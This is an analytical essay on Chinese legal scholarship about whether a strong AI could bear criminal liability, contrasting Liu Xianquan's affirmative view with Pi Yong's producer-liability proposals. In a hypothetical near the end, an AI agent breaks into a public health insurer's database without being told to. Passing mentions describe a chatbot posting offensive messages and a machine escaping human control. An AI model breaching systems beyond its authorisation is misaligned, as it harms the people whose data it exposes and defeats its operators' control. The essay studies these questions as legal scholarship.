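# Pi Yong and Liu Xianquan on whether strong AI could bear criminal liability in Chinese law

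## The legal question and the record of the debate

Chinese criminal law recognises two kinds of offender, human beings and organisations. From 2018, criminal lawyers in China argued over whether it should one day also recognise machines, if engineers ever built one that acted on a will of its own. Liu Xianquan said it should, while Pi Yong said the law ought to bind the company that makes the machine instead. Liu was writing about a future machine, so part of the argument was always about whether lawyers should be discussing it yet.

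Liu is a professor of criminal law at East China University of Political Science and Law in Shanghai. Matsumiya Takaaki of Ritsumeikan University in Japan supervised the translation of Liu's *人工知能時代における刑事責任の変遷*, "Changes in criminal responsibility in the age of artificial intelligence" (2021), and calls him China's leading researcher on economic crime. Pi is a professor at Tongji University's Shanghai International College of Intellectual Property and a research fellow at Wuhan University's Institute of Cyberspace Governance. His later work on AI focuses on particular products, with medical systems covered in *On the Criminal Law Issues of Medical Artificial Intelligence* (2021) and self-driving cars in *论自动驾驶汽车生产者的刑事责任*, "On the criminal responsibility of producers of self-driving cars" (2022).

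### What Chinese law requires of an offender

Under Article 17 of the Criminal Law, a person is criminally responsible for any crime from the age of sixteen, and from fourteen for a short list of serious crimes such as intentional homicide, rape and robbery. Since March 2021, prosecutors have also been able to charge children of twelve and thirteen in extreme cases of killing or maiming, if the Supreme People's Procuratorate approves. The age rule is hard to apply to a machine, and the debate focused instead on the capacity that age roughly indicates.

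That capacity has two parts, recognition and control, which Chinese lawyers treat as a general requirement derived from Article 18. Under that article, a mentally ill person is not criminally responsible for harm done while unable to recognise or control his or her own conduct, once an expert assessment has confirmed the condition. Liu explains recognition as knowing the nature, consequences and effect of what one does. Ye Liangfang (2019), in *人工智能是适格的刑事责任主体吗？* ("Is artificial intelligence a qualified subject of criminal responsibility?"), ties recognition to a person's level of understanding and control to free will, and requires both. Anyone who has both can be a subject of criminal responsibility, meaning that a court can convict and punish them in their own right.

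A crime also requires a guilty state of mind. Article 14 covers intent, where the offender knows that the act will harm society and wants that result or lets it happen. Article 15 covers negligence, where the offender should have foreseen the harm and did not, or foresaw it and too readily assumed it would not occur. Courts punish negligence only where a statute expressly says so and the offender has breached a duty of care. Both Liu and Pi want that duty to rest on legal rules. Pi adds that the person must have been able to meet it, a requirement that is hard to satisfy when someone in the driver's seat has only a moment to take over a car that is already in trouble.

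A separate rule, in Articles 30 and 31, makes a company, public institution, state organ or association responsible for what the code calls a unit crime, where the law provides for one. The court normally fines the unit and also punishes the managers and other people directly responsible. The 1979 code had no such rule. According to Liu, one important reason was that its principal punishments, such as imprisonment and death, could not apply to an organisation. The legislature added unit crime in the 1997 revision, creating an offender without a body. One point in dispute is whether that is any precedent for a machine.

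### Strong and weak AI

Liu traces the phrase "strong AI" to the American philosopher John Searle, who used it for the idea that a suitably programmed computer would really think and not just be a tool for studying thought. Chinese criminal lawyers adopted the phrase to name a type of machine.

In Liu's scheme, an ordinary robot follows its program and does not learn. His example is the cash machine, which can check a password but has hardly any other function of a human brain. A weak intelligent robot learns by training neural networks on large amounts of data, but it does not make its own decisions. A strong one decides and acts from its own consciousness and will, and its capacity to recognise and control no longer depends on its programmers. Liu estimates that the cash machine is 10 to 30 per cent "human", weak AI perhaps 50 to 70 per cent, and strong AI 90 per cent or more. He offers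 no way of measuring these shares, so they are best read as illustrations.

This definition distinguishes strong AI from weak AI by whether it has a will, so a machine can outdo people at a task and still be weak AI. Liu's examples of weak AI include the programs that beat the world's Go champions and a system for reading MRI scans that beat hospital doctors in a 2017 competition, narrowly on accuracy and by a wide margin on speed.

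Ye, a professor at Zhejiang University, adds breadth of ability to the distinction between weak and strong AI. He defines weak AI as solving problems in a particular field without consciousness or will, and strong AI as able to do everything that people do and aware of itself and its surroundings. The addition makes little difference to the legal question, since the same question would arise for a machine with narrow abilities and a will of its own.

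The definitions matter because the two camps could easily argue about different kinds of AI. Supporters of the affirmative view think a strong AI could be a subject of criminal responsibility, while supporters of the negative view think no AI can or should be one. Ye complained that the affirmative camp was talking about future machines while its opponents replied with facts about today's. This complaint does not fit Pi well, because he also rejects criminal responsibility for future machines, arguing that people develop AI to use it and must never let it form a will beyond their control.

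The camps agree about weak AI. Ye records the common position that when a system commits a "crime" within its programming, it is the tool of its developer or user, who is responsible for the result. Liu holds that weak AI has no independent capacity to recognise and control, and therefore cannot bear responsibility. Pi regards even a fully driverless car as a means of transport, comparable to a horse bred to carry people.

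Pi and Liu agree that humans should be criminally liable, but this leaves open whether that means programmers, manufacturers, owners or passengers. Liu would hold the developer and the user liable according to their own intent or negligence. Where the limits of technology made the harm unforeseeable, he would call it an accident for which nobody is liable. Pi thinks the existing offences fit the makers of self-driving cars so poorly that China needs new ones.

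### Why the argument began when it did

On 8 July 2017 the State Council, China's central government, issued its *New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan*, which made AI a national strategy and also addressed its risks and the law. Liu cites the government's commitment to establish laws, ethical norms and policies for AI, and ways to assess and control its safety. Pi cites the requirement that AI development be safe, reliable and controllable, and the call to speed up safety rules for self-driving cars. Both could present their proposals as responses to the same official request.

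In *人工智能法学研究的反智化批判*, "A critique of the anti-intellectual turn in legal research on AI", Liu Yanhong (2019) described an explosive growth of criminal-law writing on the subject from 2017 and suggested that the plan's policy signal may have set it off. Liu Yanhong, a law professor at Southeast University and no ally of Liu Xianquan, meant this as a criticism and wondered how much of the work was academic show. Ye observed that criminal lawyers, unlike scholars in other fields, concentrated on whether the machine itself could be responsible. In *刑事合规视野下人工智能的刑法评价进路*, "Approaches to AI in criminal law from the perspective of criminal compliance", Yu Chong complained that some of the work was "science-fiction criminal law" and neglected data security and the regulation of algorithms.

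The plan was not the only prompt for the debate. In October 2017 Saudi Arabia gave citizenship to Sophia, a talking robot with a human face that had earlier produced a sentence about wanting to destroy humanity. According to Liu Yanhong, this unsettled many jurists, although AI scientists regarded the robot as little more than a publicity device. In March 2018 an Uber car in self-driving mode killed a pedestrian in Arizona. The accident came too late to start the debate, but later papers could cite it as a case in which someone died while a machine was steering.

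Neither Sophia nor the Uber car was strong AI, but Liu Xianquan argued that criminal lawyers should write about it anyway, and he presented his reason as a wager. If lawyers prepare for strong AI and it never comes, they will have worried needlessly but nobody will be worse off. If they assume it will never come and it does, they will be helpless, because legislation is slow and a machine with its own will might by then be impossible to regulate. Liu relied on the warnings of the physicist Stephen Hawking and discounted reassurance from business leaders such as Robin Li of Baidu, who he thought had profits to protect.

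Liu Yanhong attacked this attitude without naming him, objecting that by the same reasoning lawyers should already be drafting rules for extraterrestrials and Iron Man. Liu Yanhong also argued that if strong AI really did surpass human beings, it would have no reason to accept a legal framework they had designed for it beforehand. The objection exposes a weakness in Liu Xianquan's wager, which works only if preparation takes almost no effort and would still bind the machine when it arrived. He argues for neither at any length. His point that legislation is slow still stands, but it supports early thought about AI in general at least as well as it supports a penal code for robots.

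### The main texts in order

Liu and Hu Hejia made an early case for the affirmative view in the first 2018 issue of the Shanghai journal *Faxue* (Law Science). Their article, "论人工智能时代智能机器人的刑事责任能力", concerns the capacity of intelligent robots for criminal responsibility. Ye quotes its thesis that a robot that has acquired consciousness and will through deep learning should bear responsibility for seriously harmful acts outside its programming. Later that year, Lu Youxue and Dou Zezheng applied the idea to traffic law, arguing in *Academic Exchange* that a self-driving car could itself commit the offence of causing a traffic accident.

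Pi published his general statement of the negative view, "人工智能刑事法治的基本问题" ("Basic questions of criminal law and AI"), in the fifth 2018 issue of *Comparative Law Research*. In 2022 he refers back to it for the claims that it makes no sense to give AI legal status first and then wait for it to offend before punishing it, and that the law should punish producers who refuse to carry out their safety duties. Shi Fang also rejected criminal status for AI in the last 2018 issue of *Science of Law*, and Ye quotes Shi rather than Pi to represent the negative side.

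Liu followed with a broader article in the first 2019 issue of *Faxue*. It describes ordinary robots as "yesterday", weak AI as "today" and strong AI as "tomorrow", under headings that borrow two lines from the Tang poet Li Bai. Matsumiya introduced the article to Japanese readers in Ritsumeikan University's law journal in 2021. In an afterword, Matsumiya ranks three scholars by their readiness to hold AI criminally responsible, with Liu the most willing, Zhang Liqing of Taiwan reluctant, and Matsumiya himself in between.

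The critics responded within months. Ye's article appeared in the fourth 2019 issue of *Global Law Review* and Liu Yanhong's in the fifth issue of *Oriental Law*. Pi applied the negative view to particular industries. In a 2021 paper, he denies that medical AI can be an independent subject of medical crimes. In a paper on self-driving cars, published in the first 2022 issue of *Comparative Law Research*, he takes the same position on the car and sets out in detail what its producer should be held responsible for.

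Liu and Pi hold opposed positions, but neither names the other in the two papers where one might most expect it. Liu's 2019 article quotes and rejects a critic, Huang Yunbo, who had dismissed forecasts about AI as guesswork, but does not mention Pi. Liu was still consulting web pages for that article in December 2018, when Pi's earlier article had already appeared. Pi's 2022 paper cites Lu and Dou as the representatives of the affirmative view and leaves Liu out. Either man may have named the other elsewhere.

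When Pi rejects Lu and Dou's proposal, he in effect rejects much of Liu's too. Lu and Dou wanted to punish a car by deleting its data, modifying its program or destroying it for good. Liu's list of penalties for strong AI includes all three measures. He would also restrict or take away the liberty of robots that have bodies, and he allows for fines and the loss of rights if the law one day grants robots property or political rights. Liu, in turn, devotes part of his 2019 article to unnamed scholars who object that no punishment in the Chinese code could apply to a robot.

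## Whether a strong AI could have the capacity for responsibility

Liu argues that as engineers move from ordinary robots to weak AI and then to strong AI, machines become better able to recognise and control their own conduct, and human consciousness and will play a smaller part in what they do. He calls this a trade-off between person and machine. He also holds that self-determination and free will are the core of criminal responsibility, so responsibility must fall on whoever makes the decision. On this view, humans are responsible for what weak AI does because they still make the decisions, but a strong AI would make its own decisions and would therefore be responsible for them.

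A gain in the machine's control does not by itself release anybody from responsibility, because two people can both control the same crime, as when they plan a killing and carry it out together. Liu accepts this for machines as well, and would convict a strong AI alongside its developer or user if they committed a crime jointly. His argument requires only that a machine could come to decide for itself.

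### What the percentages rest on

Liu's estimates of the "human" share in each kind of machine begin with a dispute about bank fraud. Some Chinese scholars treated the cash machine as a mere machine, others treated it as the equivalent of a person, and Liu took a position in between. Liu reasoned that checking a password is a function of the human brain, so a thief who uses someone else's card deceives the machine and commits fraud. In 2006, Xu Ting had about 170 yuan in the account but withdrew more than 170,000 yuan from a faulty cash machine. In Liu's view this was theft, because Xu exploited a breakdown without deceiving anyone.

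He gives the cash machine only 10 to 30 per cent because it lacks emotion, movement, sensation and language. His only support for giving weak AI 50 to 70 per cent is a footnote on the 2017 contest in reading MRI scans, which tested a single task. He gives strong AI 90 per cent and allows that it could exceed 100, although there is no strong AI to measure.

The figures also change meaning between weak and strong AI. In weak AI, the "human" share is intelligence that developers have put into the machine, and Liu concludes that developers and users should bear heavier responsibility than the people behind an ordinary robot. In strong AI, the share is the machine's likeness to a person, and he concludes that the machine should bear responsibility itself. A higher number therefore counts against the developer at 70 per cent but against the machine at 90. The number alone cannot explain this switch,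 which Liu attributes to the arrival of an independent will. He relies on the idea that enough change in quantity brings about a change in quality, perhaps suddenly, but this does not identify anything a court could look for.

### The argument for strong AI

Liu applies the two legal capacities to strong AI. The machine would perceive facts through electronic eyes and ears, and would judge the nature and consequences of its act by the moral and legal norms in its program. Fast processing and large amounts of data would let it control the act precisely, and technology modelled on the brain would let it choose whether to act.

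Liu then compares the machine with a company. A company exists only through its members and has only a collective will, whereas a strong AI would be an individual with its own will. Since the legislature accepted companies as offenders in 1997, he sees no reason to refuse a machine that more closely resembles a person. Ye replies that people make up the board and the shareholders' meeting, so every corporate crime involves human knowledge and will. This makes corporate crime a poor precedent, but it does not answer Liu's main claim that the machine itself would have knowledge and will.

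Liu also cites a 2016 European Parliament report that proposed making the most complex autonomous robots "electronic persons", and Saudi Arabia's grant of citizenship to the robot Sophia. He concedes that neither the robots in the report nor Sophia came close to making independent decisions. The passage he quotes from the European proposal is about paying for damage and dealing with third parties, so it is at most a precedent for holding robots liable in civil law.

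A more basic difficulty is that Liu's conclusion follows only because his definition already contains it. He defines a strong AI as a machine with its own capacity to recognise and control, and then gives that capacity as his reason for holding it responsible. Zhen Hang (2024), in *人工智能刑法"主体性"否定* ("The negation of the 'subjectivity' of artificial intelligence in criminal law"), warns that lawyers who look for the answer inside criminal-law theory will argue in a circle, and turns to cognitive science instead. Whether anyone could build a machine with that capacity remains open, as does how a court would know that someone had.

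### Inside or outside the programme

Liu and Hu come closest to offering a test with their condition that the robot act outside its designed programme. A robot acting within the programme carries out the will of its developer or user, but on their view a robot acting outside it carries out its own will.

It is unclear what acting "outside the programme" means for a learning system. Its developers write a training procedure, but nobody writes down much of what the system later does. If acting outside the programme means doing things nobody wrote down, weak AI does so every day. If it means acting contrary to what the developers wanted, then every defect counts, and Liu himself rejects that result. When a self-driving car breaks traffic rules because its program has gone wrong, he traces the fault to the people who designed it. He takes the same view of Norman, a system that researchers at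 the Massachusetts Institute of Technology trained in 2018 on images and texts about death, and which produced grim results. He writes that Norman has no consciousness or will because its descriptions of the world still depend on the researchers' data and program.

The last feature to consider is unpredictability. Chu Chencheng (2018), in *人工智能时代刑法归责的走向* ("Where attribution in criminal law is heading in the age of AI"), defines a "self-controlled" machine as one that acts without human instructions, has some discretion, and learns and adapts so that people cannot predict its specific acts. Chu treats this unpredictability as just a feature of how the machine works, and so does Pi. Pi's example is Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that began posting offensive messages after talking with users on its first day online, and he expects that a self-driving car that learns on disorderly roads may stop obeying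 traffic rules. In a passage that Ye quotes, the lawyers Sabine Gless of Switzerland and Thomas Weigend of Germany write that a machine can learn and make decisions that no one could foresee and still have no awareness of its own freedom.

Unforeseen behaviour therefore shows that people failed to predict the machine, which does not prove that it has a will, since people also fail to predict the weather. Such behaviour might be evidence of a will if other signs accompanied it, but Liu's 2019 article names none. Liu also holds that nobody is liable when technical limits made the harm unforeseeable. A court dealing with unforeseen harm would therefore have to decide whether it was an accident involving weak AI or a crime by a strong one, and the outward facts could be identical. Wu Yisen (2025) makes a similar criticism in *人工智能犯罪归责的行为主体论路径* ("The behavioural subject theory approach to liability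 attribution for AI-related crimes"), arguing that supporters of machine responsibility cannot determine when their theory starts to apply.

### Pi's and Shi Fang's objections

Pi's objection, which he made in 2018 and restated in 2022, is mostly about what people should permit. He argues that people would never let a machine form its own will and then compete with them for interests and for power over society. He is not arguing here that such a will is impossible. Liu answers this objection, though without addressing Pi, by arguing that the step from weak to strong AI may come suddenly and that human wishes cannot alter it. Neither man offers evidence on how a will would arise in a machine. If Liu is right, a ban could fail, and a machine would then have the relevant capacity without the law recognising it. Pi could accept that, since he wants the law to act on the makers well before that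 point.

Pi also cites the German scholar Horst Eidenmüller, who argues that following a rule requires understanding what it means, and that robots lack this understanding. This is a problem for Liu's account of recognition, because a machine can store moral and legal norms in its program without understanding them, and Liu does not say what more it would need.

Shi Fang, whose 2018 article Ye quotes, denies that AI has the autonomous recognition and control that criminal law requires. Shi argues that without them, a machine lacks the basis in human purposive reason needed to hold it to account. Liu can agree about weak AI, because he too thinks its capacities depend on its programmers. He would reply that strong AI differs because it is independent of its programmers. Shi's appeal to human reason might defeat that reply, but only if not being human is enough to disqualify a machine, which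 is the point in dispute.

Ye wanted a permanent denial that AI could have the capacity for responsibility, and found this kind of opposition half-hearted. Ye complained that some opponents hardly argued at all, and that those who relied on the state of present technology left open the possibility that a later machine could qualify.

### Ye on ability, and what machines have since discovered

Part of that denial concerns what machines can do. Ye says the chess computer Deep Blue and the Go program AlphaGo won by applying brute-force computing to huge amounts of data, each within a single field. Ye likens such a match to a spelling contest in which one player relies on memory while the other has a team looking up words in a dictionary. Common sense is harder for machines. A three-year-old knows that moving a toy block changes its position but not its shape or colour. A programmer would have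 to state this explicitly for a machine, and the number of such facts grows enormously outside the laboratory. Ye concludes that machines copy what people already know and have no way, in theory or in technology, to reach new knowledge.

Machines have since found new knowledge. *Discovering faster matrix multiplication algorithms with reinforcement learning* (Alhussein Fawzi and colleagues, 2022) presented AlphaTensor, a DeepMind system that searches for faster ways to multiply matrices, which are grids of numbers. For two four-by-four matrices, in arithmetic that uses only 0 and 1, AlphaTensor found a method that needs 47 multiplications. The best method people had found needed 49, and it consisted of applying the mathematician Volker Strassen's 1969 method twice.

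AlphaTensor could not have copied the method from people, because nobody had it. This is true even if AlphaTensor, a descendant of AlphaGo, only applies more of the brute force Ye described. *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models*, by Bernardino Romera-Paredes and colleagues (2023), describes FunSearch, a system that has a language model (a program trained to predict text) write short programs and keeps the ones that score best. FunSearch found a set of 512 points in an eight-dimensional grid with no three on a line, while the largest such set known before had 496.

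Machines are also not confined to a single field. The language models behind ChatGPT, the chatbot OpenAI released in 2022, translate, write software and answer questions on law or medicine without a separate system for each. This evidence refutes the claims about single fields and new knowledge, but it does not test the toy block example, which concerns everyday physical knowledge.

### Consciousness

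Ye's conclusion could hold without those claims. Ye grants that machines may one day match or surpass people in recognition, but puts their control permanently at "zero" because control requires free will, which requires consciousness. On Ye's view, engineers can neither put consciousness into a machine nor expect it to arise there.

Ye considers several ways engineers might try to make a machine conscious. They might copy a brain, but its structure is too complex and too little understood. They might give a machine a child's curiosity, but Ye regards machine learning as calculation and nothing like a child's wish to know. They might connect a brain to a computer, but so far people mostly operate machines through devices such as keyboards. Even if scientists worked out how the brain produces consciousness, Ye says, they could not transfer it to silicon, because consciousness develops over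 a human life and a machine does not grow up.

Much of this is an argument from ignorance. If nobody knows how consciousness arises, it is hard to see how anyone could know that silicon will never have it. Ye also argues that a driverless car has no will because it does not move until a person starts it. But power over a machine does not prove that the machine lacks a will, since a prisoner who cannot leave the cell until a guard unlocks it still has one.

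The mathematical discoveries do not settle the question in Liu's favour either. Anyone can count the multiplications or check that no three points lie on a line, and the result would be the same whether or not the machine that found the answer was conscious. Ye mentions but rejects the view that intelligence can exist without consciousness, so that a system might solve problems better than people do with no idea of what it was doing. The discoveries are consistent with that view, and equally consistent with a conscious machine. They are relevant to recognition, on which Ye had already partly conceded, but hardly at all to control.

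### Liu's Kantian argument

After ChatGPT's release, Liu returned to the subject in *生成式人工智能的发展与刑事责任能力的生成* ("The development of generative AI and the emergence of capacity for criminal responsibility"), published in the journal *Faxue Luntan* in 2024. He still classes ChatGPT and similar systems as weak AI, but he thinks generative AI may change the range of possible offenders. He argues that a system cannot be ruled incapable of responsibility forever just because it is not human, is not alive, has no human brain, or fits none of the existing penalties. The point about the brain answers Ye's argument from silicon, but it shows only that lacking a human brain does not rule out a machine having a will.

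Liu's positive argument draws on Immanuel Kant. Kant held that human beings are part of nature and subject to its causes, but that as rational beings they are also subject to a moral law they give themselves. Because they recognise that they ought to follow this law, they must regard themselves as free to do so. Liu suggests that generative AI, like humanity, may be subject to both natural and moral law. He infers that it may have free will, and so may meet what he calls the most essential condition of criminal responsibility.

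The premise about the moral law is the difficult one. Kant requires the agent to accept the law as its own, so producing sound moral advice is not enough to satisfy it. In a 2019 article, Liu recommended writing human ethics into a robot's program as the most direct way to make it comply, which in Kant's terms imposes the law from outside. But Liu also notes in the same article that people are not born knowing right from wrong and have to learn it, which offers a possible defence. If a moral education leaves a child capable of autonomy, training might do the same for a machine. Ye uses Kant to argue the opposite, taking free choice to be choice by pure reason and denying that a machine has the self-awareness or the judgement of value to make such a choice.

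Even if the argument succeeds, it shows only that a machine may have free will, and a court would need more than that to convict. Chinese courts can assume that adult defendants have capacity and call on an expert when mental illness puts it in doubt. The expert can draw on long experience of how people behave with and without that capacity, but nobody has comparable experience of machines.

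## Punishing the machine or holding its producer responsible

A court that convicted a strong AI would have to sentence it, but China's legislature wrote the existing penalties for people and organisations. Supporters of criminal liability for AI therefore proposed new ones, usually deleting the machine's data, rewriting its program or permanently destroying it. Pi credits these proposals to Lu and Dou. Liu Renwen, an opponent of machine responsibility who wrote for a joint Japanese-Chinese symposium, traces them to Liu and Hu's article, which came out a few months earlier in 2018.

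### Liu's penalties

In his 2019 article, Liu sorts the penalties by whether the machine has a body. If a strong AI exists only as software, he treats the program as its life. Deleting data would remove the information the machine needs to commit the crime, which he compares to cutting off a murderer's hands. Rewriting the program would restrict what the machine can learn and which data it can access, until it could act only within human control. Deleting the whole program would amount to executing the machine. The court would choose among these penalties according to the harm done to society.

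Liu models the penalties for a robot with a body on the ones people face, because such a robot is more like a person. A court could confine the robot, and its keepers would enter ethical and legal norms into it again during the sentence. Liu counts this as education and reform. The keepers would scrap a robot that could not be reformed.

By Liu's own definitions, rewriting a machine's program is closer to execution than to a prison term, although he places it in the middle of his scale of penalties. He says it would remove the machine's independent capacity to recognise and control, which is what separates strong AI from weak AI. The machine would still work, but it would no longer be a subject of criminal responsibility.

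### Whether punishment would do anything

Ye objects that a machine feels nothing. Ye draws on the philosopher Jeremy Bentham and the German jurist Feuerbach, who held that punishment deters because people know in advance that a crime will bring them more pain than satisfaction. A machine takes no pleasure in crime and does not suffer from the sentence, so the threat of punishment cannot deter it. Following a proposal by Rosalind Picard of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, engineers have tried to give computers emotions, but Ye regards the results as calculation that imitates feeling.

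Some scholars had replied that the law can punish anything, since European courts once tried animals. A church court at Autun in France tried rats in 1522 for destroying crops, and the comparative lawyer William Ewald counted more than two hundred animal trials between the ninth and nineteenth centuries. Ye answers that the animals could not connect the trial with what they had done, and that the verdicts deterred neither other animals nor people.

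Liu Renwen also cites Zhou Mingchuan's argument that deleting data takes no right away from the machine and only restricts its owner's property, and Shi Fang's doubt that it would comfort victims. Liu Renwen asks why, if a corrected program would stop the machine from offending, its designers did not install that program from the start.

Liu's main reply is that a legislature first decides what counts as a crime and then finds a way to punish it, as China did when it created unit crime and the fines for it. He adds that machines may one day have feelings and a sense of touch, in which case courts could consider even the existing penalties for humans.

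The point about order refutes arguments that rely on the present list of penalties, but not Ye's view that no penalty for a machine could work. Liu's comparison with the murderer's hands suggests a better defence, that a machine without the necessary data cannot repeat the crime, whether or not it suffers. But the state can prevent a repeat without a conviction. Liu Renwen proposes that when a machine has seriously harmed people and the evidence shows it will go on doing so, the judicial authorities should take expert advice and order the danger removed. This would not require proof that the machine had a will or deserved blame.

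A conviction would have to add something to such an order, and deterrence is one possibility. Deterrence may not require pain. A machine with its own aims would have a reason to obey the law if it understood that committing a crime would take away its means of pursuing them. Liu does not make this argument in 2019, and his definition of strong AI includes a will but does not specify whether the machine would mind losing its future.

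### The comparison with companies

Liu Xianquan's preferred precedent is unit crime. Later in 2019, in a reply to his critics that Liu Renwen quotes, he argued that companies aren't alive either, so being alive cannot be a condition of criminal responsibility.

Ye agrees that a company has no body to punish, but says that punishing it works through the people behind it. A fine takes shareholders' money, which gives them a reason to improve the management and set up a compliance programme. A strong AI has no such people behind it. If people were making its decisions, it would be weak AI by Liu's own definition, and he would punish those people instead.

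Liu Renwen adds that companies had legal standing in civil and administrative law before they had it in criminal law, and that a company keeps the proceeds of its crimes, whereas a machine can own nothing. These points are weaker than Ye's, since the legislature could let machines own property, and Liu Xianquan's proposal to fine them depends on its doing so. Ye's point would still hold after such a reform. The history of unit crime shows that Chinese law can recognise an offender that is not human, but it gives no reason to expect that a fine would change how a machine behaves. Liu Xianquan insists that a strong AI would be more like a person than a company is, but this does not help his case, because fines on companies never depended on companies being like people.

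### Pi's objection to the whole sequence

Pi thinks the law should never reach the point of sentencing a machine. His premise is that people would never allow AI a will beyond their control, so punishing a machine only after it had offended would be too late. His comparison of a self-driving car with a horse rests on the same view. In a passage from 2018 that Liu Renwen quotes, Pi notes that animals also have some ability to recognise and control, yet cannot be offenders. He concludes that the capacity the law requires must concern the norms of human society.

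The horse is a fair comparison for the cars that companies make now but a poor one for strong AI as Liu imagines it, because that machine would judge its acts by legal norms and could choose to break them.

In 2022 Pi added that the car logically cannot be responsible for preventing the risk, because it is the source of that risk. This does not follow, since a human driver is both a source of risk and responsible for preventing it. Pi himself relies on the principle that whoever controls events must answer for them.

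Pi has a better practical argument. He quotes an article by Ye and Ma Luyao warning that rashly treating AI as an offender would worsen "organised irresponsibility", in which many people contribute to a harm and nobody is held responsible. If the machine can take the blame, its maker has less reason to make it safe. Liu would convict a developer who committed a crime jointly with a strong AI, but he gives no separate rule for a developer who carelessly released one that then committed a crime on its own.

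Liu asked whether a machine would be responsible if it already had a will and used it to do serious harm, and none of this answers that question. The claim that people would not allow such a machine may be a prediction, which could be wrong, or a demand, which people could disobey. Ye mentions the ban on human cloning as a model for AI research, but a child cloned in breach of that ban would still grow up able to commit a crime and stand trial for it.

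Pi could reply that the answer makes little practical difference. While people can still control the machine, they can switch it off or rewrite it without a trial. Once they cannot, no court could carry out the sentence, and Liu Renwen asks whether people could destroy a machine capable of enslaving them. Liu Xianquan's penalties therefore need an offender independent enough to be guilty but weak enough to arrest. Such a machine is conceivable, such as a single robot in one building, but it falls far short of the catastrophe he gives as his reason for legislating early.

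### One fatal crash under both schemes

To compare Pi's and Liu's rules for human liability, suppose a fully self-driving car kills a pedestrian at night because its cameras fail to detect her in the glare of other cars' headlights. The passenger had only entered a destination, and no law required anyone in the car to watch the road or take over.

Liu and Pi would both acquit the passenger. Liu argues that a passenger who does not interfere with the car contributes nothing to the crash. Pi argues that entering a destination breaks no traffic rule, and that the passenger cannot foresee what the algorithm will do in an emergency.

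Liu traces even a malfunction to the designer. Convicting the designer of negligence would require a breach of a legal duty of care, and Liu gives the example of a rule that designers must ensure the car obeys traffic regulations. He wants the duty to be a demanding professional one because the technology is risky and only experts understand it. If the designer breached such a duty and should have foreseen the failure, the designer is guilty. If the limits of the technology made the failure unforeseeable, the death is an accident and nobody is guilty.

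Pi doubts that existing offences cover the producers of self-driving cars. The crime of causing a traffic accident requires someone to break traffic rules and directly endanger traffic, but the producer only made the car and did not drive it. The crime of producing goods that fail safety standards requires a standard, and Pi found in 2022 that fully self-driving cars had none. A strict standard would delay the cars, while a lax one would be a "licence to kill", because a producer that met it could treat deaths as a business cost. He cites the Ford Pinto, an American car whose fuel tank could explode in a collision. Ford knew of the defect but left the cars on the road because it calculated that a recall would cost more than compensation.

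Even a good standard would cover the car only as it leaves the factory. If the car keeps learning afterwards, its algorithm changes in ways the producer does not control, and it becomes hard to say that the way it was made caused the crash.

Pi is stricter than Liu about foreseeability in one respect. China's Product Quality Law excuses a producer when science could not have detected the defect at the time of sale, but Pi would not apply this excuse to known weaknesses such as poor vision in very bright or dim light. He does, however, reject the theory that a vague unease about a learning system makes its producer negligent for whatever it later does. A producer can know that some crashes will happen without being able to foresee a particular one, and Pi thinks the theory comes close to punishing people for results alone.

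Pi proposes that the producer's duty should run from manufacture until the car is no longer in use. At the factory, the producer would have to meet a state safety standard that covers the algorithms as well as the mechanical parts. Once the car was on the road, the producer would have to monitor it, block unauthorised changes to its algorithms, and supply updates that had passed testing and official review. If the producer detected serious danger, or a passenger pressed an emergency button, the producer would have to bring the car to safety remotely. Refusing to perform these duties would be a newly created offence in serious cases. Pi also wants a state agency to inspect the algorithms before and during use.

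Under Pi's scheme, a prosecutor in the night-time crash would ask what the producer knew about glare and how it responded. A producer that left the cars running unchanged after its monitoring had shown repeated failures would risk conviction, even if nobody could have predicted this death. One that had found the problem and was properly testing a repair would probably escape conviction, as it probably would under Liu's rules. Pi's scheme does not guarantee that someone will be held responsible for every death. Its advantage over Liu's rules, which concentrate on the design, is that it takes account of the producer's conduct after the sale.

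Pi's scheme also has gaps. He does not explain whether a producer "refuses" by neglecting the duty or only by ignoring an order from a regulator. He requires serious consequences in one place and serious circumstances in another, and serious circumstances could include a dangerous failure that killed nobody. He also wants producers to stop cars from learning by themselves after delivery, though he conceded earlier that this would hold the technology back.

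The result changes if the car swerves onto the pavement to save its passenger from an obstacle. Pi would have the safety standard forbid the car from steering danger towards bystanders and require it to brake in its own lane if it cannot avoid a collision. A producer that programmed it otherwise would commit the existing product offence. The German lawyer Thomas Weigend would let the program protect the larger number of people. Pi replies that a car cannot reliably count likely victims, and that a producer who decides calmly in advance cannot plead an emergency.

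### Chinese traffic law in 2026

Both schemes depend on legislation that China did not have when the two men wrote. In August 2026 the Standing Committee of the National People's Congress gave a first reading to a revised Road Traffic Safety Law with a chapter on autonomous vehicles. According to Xinhua's *China enhances legal framework for autonomous vehicles in draft road safety law* (2026), the manufacturer or importer would be responsible for handling a traffic violation that occurs while the self-driving function is on. The ordinary rules would apply if the function is off or the car only assists its driver. Caixin's *China Aims to Clarify Liability for Autonomous Cars* (2026) also describes carmakers and importers as legally responsible.

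This was still a draft. In *NPCSC Session Watch* (2026), NPC Observer expected it to pass after three readings. The law in force that August dated from 2003 and was last amended in 2021, so Pi's complaint that it had no rules for self-driving cars still held.

Like Pi's proposal, the draft makes the producer responsible for what the car does on the road. It stops well short of his scheme, because it covers responsibility for traffic violations rather than criminal liability for deaths, and his crime of refusal would require a change to the Criminal Law. The draft might help a prosecutor who followed Liu, because Liu wants negligence to be based on a legal duty. But a rule about who deals with a violation does not yet create a duty to foresee and prevent one, and Liu's rules are meant for the designer, while the draft names the company.

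Level 3 cars drive themselves but may need a person to take over. Pi wanted to limit them to experiments and training, but Xinhua reports that the first ones are already operating on public roads in designated areas.

### A hypothetical data breach

The two schemes can also be applied to a harm that doesn't involve a car. Suppose an AI agent, a program that carries out tasks by itself, breaks into a public health insurer's database without being told to. The direct effects are minor, and the company that built the agent informs the government three months later. The results of applying the schemes to this case are not either man's view.

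Under Liu's rules, the breach alone would not make the agent a strong AI, because he attributes malfunctions to the people who built the system. A court would ask whether a developer or user intended the breach and, if nobody did, whether someone caused serious harm by breaking a legal duty of care. If the effects were minor, a negligence conviction looks unlikely even if the company had been careless.

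Pi wrote his detailed duties for cars, so a legislature would first have to extend them to agents. The court would ask whether the company had monitored the agent and cut it off when danger appeared. The minor effects would matter less if the crime required only serious circumstances. The three-month delay in telling the authorities would not by itself count against the company, because Pi does not list reporting as a duty.

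## Which side later Chinese scholarship took

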